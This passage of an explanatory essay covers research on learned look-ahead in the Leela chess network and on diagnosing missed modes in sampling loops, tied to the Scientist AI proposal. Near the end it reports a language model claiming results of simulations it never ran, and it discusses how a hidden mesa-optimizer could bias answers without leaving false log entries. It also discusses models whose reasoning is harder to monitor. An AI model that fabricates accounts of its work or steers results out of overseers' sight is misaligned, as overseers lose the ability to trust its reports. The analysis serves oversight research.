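The researchers first used *activation patching*. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, so that the solution no longer worked. Then they ran the network on the original board but replaced the numbers it computed for one square with those from the changed board. If the probability of the solution fell, that square held information the network needed. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the small network's, to avoid obvious differences such as a new piece attacking the knight.

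At layer 10, patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The changed square itself and the destination of the first move also matter, but for uninteresting reasons. Among the remaining 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

The second method was *attention ablation*. Attention heads move information between squares, and one of the network's 360 heads, in layer 12, often moved it from the third move's destination to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set that single connection to zero, the log-odds fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. They also found heads that follow the movement of a particular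 piece, such as the rook, and apparently help determine what the piece could do from its new square. Blocking these heads at the third move's destination lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions.

Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the third move's destination from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. A probe shows only that the information is present, whereas the other two methods show that the network's choice depends on it.

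The average effects are large, but they vary a lot between puzzles. In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that some puzzles showed no effect. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the solver just moved to, compared with 47% before filtering. In the other 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and the single connection in layer 12 mattered less than the rest of its head.

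### More distant moves and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to longer puzzles. The network held information about the fifth move and, much more weakly, the seventh, which is the solver's fourth move. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from these later moves. It was most active when the line ended in checkmate and when the opponent had just captured on the square the solver had moved to, at any point in the line.

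Cruz also looked for alternative lines, using 609 puzzles in which Leela split its probability about evenly between two good first moves. Disrupting the first move's destination in one line made the network favour the other line, and disrupting the third move's destination often did too. This suggests that the network's choice between the two first moves depends on the moves that follow each one. Jenner described a similar informal test on a few positions with two ways to force checkmate. Interfering with either one alone left the network's evaluation high, but interfering with both made it drop.

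Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with many simpler components, most of them inactive at any moment, and traced which ones raised the probability of each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. In one position White could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and another check 35.8%. They traced the checkmate's low probability to components that overweighted the defensive role of a pawn. A shallow search inside a single pass might produce parallel pathways like these, though they could also come from separate rules of thumb for each move.

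### Is it look-ahead or pattern recognition?

A commenter on Jenner's 2024 blog post *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which shares the paper's title, objected that none of these methods can distinguish look-ahead from stored patterns. A network might learn that a knight move to g6 tends to win when the enemy king is on h8, its escape square is covered, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn exceptions, such as an enemy bishop that can drop back to block the rook. Such a network's output would also depend on whether h4 was available, so patching h4 would hurt it just as much. The difference would appear only in new positions, where look-ahead can work out an exception that was not in the training data.

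Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary. A rule about one arrangement of pieces can be extended to mirror images, then to other files, then to other pieces, and each extension makes it more like an algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle.

The critic then tested the network on 1,895 composed chess problems with a single winning move, which look unlike positions from ordinary games. It found the first move in slightly more than half of them. If it had been calculating, longer checkmates should have been harder, but it did better on them. The value head's estimates also didn't seem to reflect the discovery of a win. The average winning probability it gave was about 40% for the checkmates the network solved and 30% for those it missed, and close to zero when White was far behind in material. The critic concluded that the network relies mostly on pattern recognition, but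 conceded that look-ahead might occasionally contribute. One of the paper's researchers suggested in reply that these problems were so hard that many of the correct first moves were lucky guesses.

Later work by Cruz answers part of this objection. Cruz found the same head performing the same function at different points in a line, which a shared mechanism explains more easily than a separate pattern for each tactic. But Cruz acknowledges that the results can't show whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

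Sandmann and colleagues weaken the argument from the value head. They found that its estimate is close to an average over possible moves, weighted by how likely the policy is to play each one. In puzzles the network failed, the policy gave the winning move a probability of about 17%, and the network would have rated the position after that move a 76% win. That move contributes 13 percentage points to the average, and the other moves bring it to 23%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The network can therefore evaluate the winning line accurately and still give a low winning probability, if the policy is unlikely to play that line. For puzzles the network solved, the average was 63%, a much clearer difference than in the critic's results for composed problems.

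Researchers don't yet know whether these networks look ahead in new positions. The critic proposed removing one type of checkmate from the data used to train a network to predict forced wins, while keeping it in the data used to train the network to choose moves. A network that looks ahead should still predict the win. The test would require training new networks, because researchers can't remove a pattern from a network that has already learned it.

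### Winning moves that the last layers drop

Sandmann and colleagues studied cases where look-ahead works but the network still plays the wrong move. They read the move probabilities after each layer by switching off the later layers and passing the result to the policy head. The network played at 1,670 Elo without its last layer and 2,268 with it, so the last layer usually helps a lot.

In some puzzles it does harm. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 that it "forgot", meaning that the winning move was the top choice at an earlier layer but not in the final output. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice. In 68%, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one, neither a check nor a capture. In 63%, the winning move was still the top choice just before the network's last feed-forward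 step.

They then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar but somewhat smaller effects. The third move's destination again mattered far more than other squares, and a probe could read it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. To test whether the earlier layers needed look-ahead to find the solution, they took puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the second-to-last layer preferred the winning move. After they cut the single connection in layer 12, that move was no longer the top choice in 30% of these puzzles. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised this to 44%, while cutting other connections that carried a lot of attention had this effect in less than 8%. The information may have other routes, so the true share of puzzles that needed look-ahead could be higher, but in many of them the earlier layers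 might have found the move by pattern recognition.

Why does the network drop the right move? Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They measured safety with formulas from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish, which score things like threats and king safety, and found that the late layers increasingly favour safe moves. To test whether this caused the errors, they *steered* the network:

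1. On 10,000 positions from ordinary games, they worked out which change to the network's internal numbers would make it care more about reducing the opponent's threats.
2. They applied the opposite change at the second-to-last layer, in every position.
3. They chose the strength on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles.

The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the separate set, steering raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures, while changes in random directions helped much less. These results are good evidence that cautious play contributes to the errors. But the steered network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than recover answers the network had already found. It makes the network play more aggressively in general, which suits puzzles with sacrifices.

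The caution may be worth keeping in ordinary games. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) fine-tuned a stronger Leela network in several ways. The version trained only on puzzles improved most at tactics but lost about 260 Elo in games.

### What the outer search recovers

To test whether the training target causes the network to drop these moves, Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search placed 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, and that move was its top choice in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have corrected the network. They probably never did, and the network applied a pattern that works in ordinary positions to exceptional ones. It therefore generalized badly from a correct target, which is the main danger of amortized optimization.

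Leela's search during play can also correct the error. Sandmann and colleagues gave the search different amounts of computation and compared proposals from the full network's policy with proposals from the policy at its second-to-last layer. The table shows how often Leela played the winning move in the forgotten puzzles.

| Positions searched | Proposals from the full network | Proposals from the second-to-last layer |
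|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With the full network's proposals, the search needs nearly 32 positions to match what the earlier layer's proposals achieve with eight. The gap closes as the search continues and the proposals matter less.

On the solved puzzles, the full network's advantage is mostly without search. The earlier layer's proposals solve 76.7% of them with one position and 98.6% with eight. At eight positions, switching to those proposals would gain about 1,900 forgotten puzzles and lose about 330 solved ones. A proposer that plays worse by itself can therefore be more useful inside a search loop, at least on hard tactical puzzles.

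The correction works for two reasons. First, the network gives the winning move a low but not negligible probability, with a median of 16% in the forgotten puzzles. At that probability, four draws from the policy would have an even chance of including the winning move. Miłosz and colleagues found something similar in their network, which ranked the solution second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Second, in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head scored the position after the winning move higher than the position after the network's choice.

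When the value head is also wrong, the search has little to guide it to the winning move. The training search failed to favour the winning move in 49 forgotten puzzles, and in most of those the value head rated the position after that move as losing.

### Does look-ahead make Leela a mesa-optimizer?

Leela's network looks ahead even though Leela's code already runs an explicit search. Look-ahead alone doesn't make the network a mesa-optimizer, which would need both a search over options and an explicitly represented objective. A network could look ahead without comparing options, by following one promising line and falling back on a safe move if that line fails. Cruz's results on alternative lines are some evidence that Leela's network does compare options, but nobody has found a represented objective. Jenner thought it quite unlikely that Leela contains a general search that could pursue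 a different goal if someone swapped the objective.

Jenner also wrote that the results couldn't show whether Leela is "trying" to win or pursuing something that usually goes along with winning. Another commenter pointed out that if researchers could read a network's planned moves, they might detect a dangerous plan without finding an explicit objective. Jenner agreed that the objective may matter less for safety than the post had implied, but doubted that the methods would carry over easily from chess, where researchers know the rules exactly and can use a stronger engine to find which future line justifies a move.

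### Did the search put the look-ahead there?

The existing evidence can't show whether Leela's search increased look-ahead in the network, reduced it or made no difference. Testing this would require comparing the internals of two networks with the same architecture and similar training games, one trained to match a search and the other trained without it. No published study seems to have done this.

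Other experiments give partial evidence. The Sokoban network learned to plan without any explicit search, so a network doesn't have to imitate search to learn planning. *Beyond Search-Imitation* comes closer to the right comparison. Miłosz and colleagues trained their network further on games it played without search, and after about two thousand training steps its accuracy on mate-in-four puzzles rose from 77% to 81%. But the network had already learned from search, and they measured how well it played without examining how it chose its moves.

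In *When Search Teaches Style* (2025), AlphaZero-style networks trained with a search biased towards certain tactical moves kept some of that preference without the search. However, between two-thirds and six-sevenths of the behaviour still depended on the search, and most of the benefit disappeared on unfamiliar boards. So a proposer can absorb part of what its search does and still generalize much less well than the search.

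Chess may also be unusually well suited to look-ahead, because its rules are exact and a forced line several moves long can decide which move is best now. Jenner's impression was that the mechanisms were much less common in random positions than in the selected puzzles. Proposal networks for posterior inference often perform a different task. Paige and Wood's networks, for example, learned conditional probabilities from simulated data and were not trained on the output of a search. The closest parallel to Leela is a proposer trained on its own sampler's results, like the language model that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on the output of sequential Monte Carlo. If look-ahead moves from an outer loop into a proposal network, it is likely to be found in networks trained this way.

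## Which errors do the sampler's records reveal, and which do they miss?

Leela's search usually finds a winning move that its network has underrated, because the network still gives that move some probability. If a network gives a good candidate almost no probability, the loop will probably never try it, and the loop's records won't show that it was missed. Many other errors do appear in the records, and statisticians have standard checks for them.

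### What the loop writes down

A Metropolis–Hastings loop can save every candidate, its score, the proposal probabilities in both directions, and the decision. An importance sampler saves the weights. Sequential Monte Carlo can also save each particle's *ancestry*, the series of copies it came from. Anyone can use these records to recompute a weight or an acceptance probability and check whether the code applied the right formula.

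Records of particle ancestry are useful because the final weights reveal little about the early steps. Naesseth and colleagues give an example with 20 steps and five particles, in which the sampler runs 10,000 times and carries one particle over from each run to the next. The results varied for the last step, but those for the first step effectively rested on a single sample, because the surviving particles nearly always descended from the one carried over. Redrawing that particle's history at each step fixed the problem, though this can take much more computation on long sequences.

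### Do the chains agree?

If several chains have converged to the same target, their samples should look alike. The usual measure of agreement is R̂ ("R-hat"). For chains of n steps each,

R̂ = √( ( (n − 1)/n × W + V ) / W )

where W is the average variance within a chain and V is the variance of the chains' averages. R̂ is close to 1 when the chains agree. Suppose two long chains are stuck in different modes, with averages of 0 and 10 and a variance of 1 each. Then W is 1, V is 50, and R̂ is about 7.

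Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues showed in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) that this traditional formula fails when a chain has heavy tails or when the chains differ in variance. For example, if two chains are centred on zero but one is ten times as wide, their averages agree and R̂ stays near 1. Their version uses the ranks of the samples instead of their raw values, and compares how far each chain's samples lie from the median.

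Neither version can detect a mode that no chain has visited. In the earlier two-region example, the network proposes region B once in 1,000 draws. If four chains start in A and run for 100 steps each, there is about a two-thirds chance that all four will miss B, and their samples will then agree.

### Tests with a hidden answer

*Simulation-based calibration* tests a sampler on problems whose answers the tester knows:

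1. Draw a true value from the prior and simulate evidence from it.
2. Give the sampler only the evidence, and collect 99 roughly independent samples.
3. Count how many of the samples fall below the true value.
4. Repeat many times.

Given the evidence, the true value is a random draw from the posterior, so a correct sampler produces every count from 0 to 99 equally often. An overconfident sampler produces too many counts near 0 and 99. If half of each posterior lies below zero and the sampler returns only positive values, about half of the counts will be 0. The test can catch a missing mode because the true values come from the simulator and the network has no influence on them.

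A sampler that ignores the evidence and draws from the prior also passes this test. In the wet-grass example, it forecasts a 20% chance of rain every day, which matches the 200 or so rainy days in 1,000 simulated days. The error appears only if the tester looks separately at the 378 days when the grass was wet. It rained on about 186 of those days, but the forecast implies 76. The test uses simulated evidence, so it can miss a mode that arises only with the real evidence.

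Simulated evidence also makes it possible to bound the normalizing constant Z from both sides. Sequential Monte Carlo produces an estimate Ẑ whose average is exactly Z. The average of its logarithm is lower than log Z, because a logarithm penalises low estimates more than it rewards high ones. If Ẑ is equally likely to be half of Z or one and a half times Z, for instance, the average logarithm is 0.14 too low. The upper bound comes from a second kind of run, in which the tester inserts an exact posterior sample as one of the particles and makes sure that it survives. In those runs it is 1/Ẑ that is correct on average, so the average of log Ẑ is too high:

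average log Ẑ (ordinary runs) ≤ log Z ≤ average log Ẑ (runs with an exact sample)

As Naesseth and colleagues explain, the gap between the two averages is also an upper bound on KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q), where q is the distribution of the sampler's output. If the sampler misses half of the posterior, the exact sample lies in the missed half in about half of the runs. Its weight is then very large because the network almost never proposes samples there, so the upper estimate jumps and reveals the error.

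When the evidence is simulated, the value that generated it is the exact sample. For real evidence that value is unknown, so the tester has to use the output of a long, trusted run of another sampler instead, and will not notice any mode that both samplers miss.

### A missing mode with perfect records

Suppose a network handles the wet grass by never proposing "rain only", but proposes the other two explanations in exactly the right proportion.

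| Explanation | Score | Network's proposals | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 0.060 | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| Rain only | 0.126 | 0 | never arises |
| Sprinkler only | 0.192 | 0.762 | 0.252 |

All the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 100%, and a Metropolis–Hastings loop would accept every proposal. But the loop estimates the probability of rain as 0.24 instead of 0.49, however long it runs. The only sign of the error is that the average weight is 0.252 while P(e) is 0.378, and the user doesn't know P(e).

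Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proves that effective sample size stays high whenever a sampler reproduces part of the target exactly and ignores the rest. In one test, the target had eight clusters in 16 dimensions and the sampler covered one of them. Its effective sample size was between 98% and 99.6% of the number of draws, although it missed 87% of the target. Ordinary training can produce nearly the same result. Flows that Xu trained by minimising KL(q ‖ p) reached two of the eight clusters and missed 78% to 87% of the target, with effective sample sizes of 91% to 97%.

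Acceptance rates are little better at revealing a missed mode. For a target with two symmetric modes, *Flow-based sampling for multimodal and extended-mode distributions in lattice field theory* (2021) estimates that missing one of them at most roughly doubles the measured acceptance rate. A user who sees 60% instead of 30% is unlikely to suspect that the sampler has missed half of the target.

Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories*, measured how much of the target a flow covers. They estimated Z once from the flow's own samples and once from target samples, and divided the first estimate by the second:

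coverage ≈ (average of score/q over the flow's samples) × (average of q/score over target samples)

For the wet-grass network, this gives 0.252 × 2.646, or 0.67, which correctly indicates that a third of the posterior is missing. Nicoli and colleagues applied it to a field with two equally probable modes. On a 16 × 8 grid, a flow trained on its own output found only one mode, and its coverage was about 0.5. When they built the symmetry between the modes into the flow, it covered both. On a 64 × 8 grid, training failed even with the symmetry, and coverage fell close to zero.

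A flow trained on 50 million samples from a conventional Monte Carlo method did not have this problem. But as Nicoli and colleagues point out, anyone who has those samples can usually measure the quantity of interest on them directly. They make an exception for quantities like Z, which conventional methods can estimate only through many separate runs. A similar remedy in *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022), calculating the effective sample size from target samples, has the same drawback.

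A sampler can also find every mode but visit them in the wrong proportions. The effective sample size does help detect this error. When Xu gave 32 modes of unequal weight the same probability, 64% of the target was in the wrong place and the effective sample size was only 14%. Comparing estimates of Z did not reveal the error, because no mode was missing. This error matters less in a loop, because the weights correct it.

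### Searching from outside the network

Xu's check doesn't need samples from the target. It starts an optimizer from many random points chosen independently of the network, follows each one uphill to a mode, and estimates the mode's probability from its height and curvature. It then counts how many of the sampler's draws land near each mode. On a 16-dimensional target with 32 modes, the check estimated the missing share to within about 0.001 and used 2.7% as much computation as training. That percentage grows with the number of dimensions, and Xu expects the check to need more computation than training at around 700 dimensions.

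The check can also miss errors, because R starts will often all miss a mode that each has less than about a one-in-R chance of reaching. To guard against this, Xu compares the modes found by the full search with those found by a quarter of it. But in one run of 32 starts, both searches found the same four of eight clusters, and the estimate was off by 0.29.

On a more realistic problem, searches from 6,000 starting points found between 413 and 446 of the roughly 1,500 stable arrangements of a 13-atom cluster. At low temperature, a single arrangement has essentially all the probability, so missing the others made no significant difference. At higher temperatures, where several arrangements share the probability, the search was too erratic to use. Xu also proves that no finite number of evaluations can rule out a missing mode, since a narrow peak could always lie between the points tried.

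### Theories that nobody proposed

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the exploration challenge in their discussion of Scientist AI. They compare the network that generates theories to a visually impaired person with an altimeter who is trying to find all the mountains in the world. Patterns in the terrain can suggest where to look, but only visiting every spot would guarantee finding every mountain.

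Checking the proposed theories cannot reveal a theory that was never proposed. Suppose a theory on which a new drug is dangerous has half of the posterior probability, but the generator proposes it only once in 10,000 tries. A run of 1,000 proposals will miss it about 90% of the time. If that theory gives serious harm a probability of 0.9 and all the others give it 0.01, a run that misses the theory will report 0.01 instead of the correct value of about 0.46. Every theory in the log will still have the correct score, and every decision will follow the rule. If the generator contained a mesa-optimizer, the mesa-optimizer could influence answers in this way without creating any false entries in the log.

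This weakens the comparison between Scientist AI and a proof system in which a trusted verifier checks an untrusted prover. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what else the prover could have written, whereas a posterior probability depends on all the rival explanations, including those never proposed.

A missing theory could also leave a gap in what the inference machine learns. Scientist AI would train that machine partly on synthetic data from the proposed theories, so a theory that was never proposed would provide no training examples.

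Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system all existing human theories to evaluate. Then it can't miss a theory merely because the generator failed to rediscover it, though it can still miss one that no human has thought of.

### When a network keeps the score

So far the scores have been correct. If a learned scorer instead multiplies the true score of each candidate x by some error factor r(x), the loop converges to

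p(x) r(x) / Σ p(y) r(y)

Suppose the scorer doubles the score of "rain only", so the probability of rain comes out as 0.62 instead of 0.49. The chains still agree, the weights look normal, and a longer run only brings the answer closer to 0.62. Simulation-based calibration would catch the error if the simulated evidence came from an independent source, but not if it came from the same learned model.

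Scientist AI might need such a scorer, because for realistic theories the likelihood of the data is an intractable sum. Bengio and colleagues say the inference machine could estimate it. They expect the machine to underestimate the likelihood of theories that need a lot of computation, and they regard this as useful. Quantum mechanics gives poor predictions for large molecules when the calculations take too long to finish, so the machine would favour approximate chemical theories. But it would also underestimate the likelihood of a true theory that is hard to compute with.

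Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three language models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers broke basic rules of probability, for example by giving a set of exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to 1.1. When each question had its own conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions were in one conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for the smaller Gemma 4.

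A sampling loop that makes a new language model call for each candidate resembles the separate conversations. Scoring the candidates in one prompt should make the scores more consistent, but a theory's score may then depend on which other theories are in the prompt. If it does, the loop no longer has a fixed target. A user can test for inconsistency by submitting the same theory in different words, though a scorer that passes may still be wrong.

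Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update probabilities correctly. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, gave each model the exact probabilities governing each world, and compared its posterior with the correct one as results came in. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models were far off after a few experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it were almost exactly right in the simple version.

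In a harder version, the likelihood was an integral with no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working Monte Carlo estimator and closely approximated the correct posterior. A model's account of its own calculation may therefore be made up, unlike a log written by the program that did the calculation.

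Filbry and colleagues conclude that language models may no longer need strict outside procedures for updating their beliefs, though the researchers would still keep an explicit record of those beliefs. Their protein experiments support this conclusion for models that already have the right likelihoods. The experiments don't show that a model can supply likelihoods for open-ended scientific theories, as a learned scorer must.

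### Remedies and their price

The fixed, broad distribution that Brofos and colleagues suggest mixing into Metropolis–Hastings proposals also limits importance weights. Statisticians call this a *defensive mixture*. If the broad distribution supplies a fraction ε of the proposals, no weight exceeds 1/ε times its value under that distribution alone. Mixing does little harm when the network is good, because no weight exceeds 1/(1 − ε) times its value under the network alone, an increase of at most 11% when ε = 0.1.

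If 10% of the proposals are drawn uniformly from the three explanations, and the rest come from the wet-grass network that never proposes "rain only", then "rain only" appears about three times in 100 draws, with about 15 times the weight of the others. The estimate of rain now converges to the correct value, 0.49, but the effective sample size falls from 100% to 26%, so a user who looked only at effective sample size would prefer the original sampler, which gives the wrong answer.

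Using a broad distribution as the fixed part of the mixture helps little in large problems, and it isn't clear what such a distribution would be for scientific theories. Bengio and colleagues' list of human theories could be used instead.

Combining several independently trained proposers can fill gaps in their coverage if they miss different parts of the target. When k networks are mixed equally, no weight is more than k times what it would be under any one of them, but the user has to train k networks and evaluate all k proposal probabilities for every draw. Separate training also doesn't guarantee that the networks miss different parts. Xu trained a diffusion-style sampler five times on a target with 32 modes, and each version reached only one mode. Each missed 57% of the target, which is the share outside the heaviest mode, so all five had evidently found that same mode and combining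 them would not have improved coverage.

*Tempering* makes it easier to move between modes by raising the target to a power β below 1, which flattens it. If every path between two explanations passes through mixtures a million times less probable than either, β = 0.1 reduces that factor to about four. Parallel tempering runs a chain at each of several values of β and sometimes swaps the states of two chains, i and j, with probability

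min( 1, (p(x_j) / p(x_i))^(β_i − β_j) )

This leaves each chain's target unchanged, so the chain at β = 1 still samples from the right distribution. Xu tried it with 16 values of β on the target with 32 modes. The method gave the missing share correctly to four decimal places, but needed about 16 times as much computation as the search for modes. With a third as many steps, its error was 0.012.

*Annealing* uses the same idea during training, with a target that starts flat and gradually sharpens. In *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule* (2025), one run lost a mode, and its effective sample size also dropped suddenly. It may be worth keeping a log of training as well as sampling, since the effective sample size might look normal again by the end.

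For a high-stakes query, the user can also run the loop for longer. If n independent proposals have produced nothing from some region, we can be 95% confident that the network proposes that region less than 3/n of the time. So 10,000 proposals are enough to find nearly anything that the network proposes more than three times in 10,000, and each halving of that limit doubles the computation. But the limit applies only to the network's probability for the region, and the target's probability could still be large.

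### Reading the network instead

Looking inside the network could in principle reveal missing candidates that the log can't, because the network may represent a theory without proposing it. Leela provides a small example, since some of the winning moves it failed to play ranked first at an earlier layer. But the researchers knew the rules of chess and could identify the right move independently of the network.

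No complete account is available for larger models. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now focuses more on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made more progress. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

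Lindsey also considers this urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An outer loop's log doesn't deteriorate in this way, because the program writes it. But as proposal networks get more capable, more of the reasons for proposing one theory over another could lie inside a single call, which the log doesn't cover.

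Imperfect interpretability tools might still be useful for finding candidate theories. If a tool suggests that the network represents a theory it hasn't proposed, the user can add that theory to the candidates the loop scores. A false reading would waste one trial and do little other harm, so the tool wouldn't need to be very reliable. Sandmann and colleagues did something similar when they gave Leela's search the move probabilities from the network's second-to-last layer, which helped short searches find more of the forgotten winning moves. This approach can't recover a theory that the network doesn't represent, which would have to come from elsewhere, such as a different model or a human scientist.
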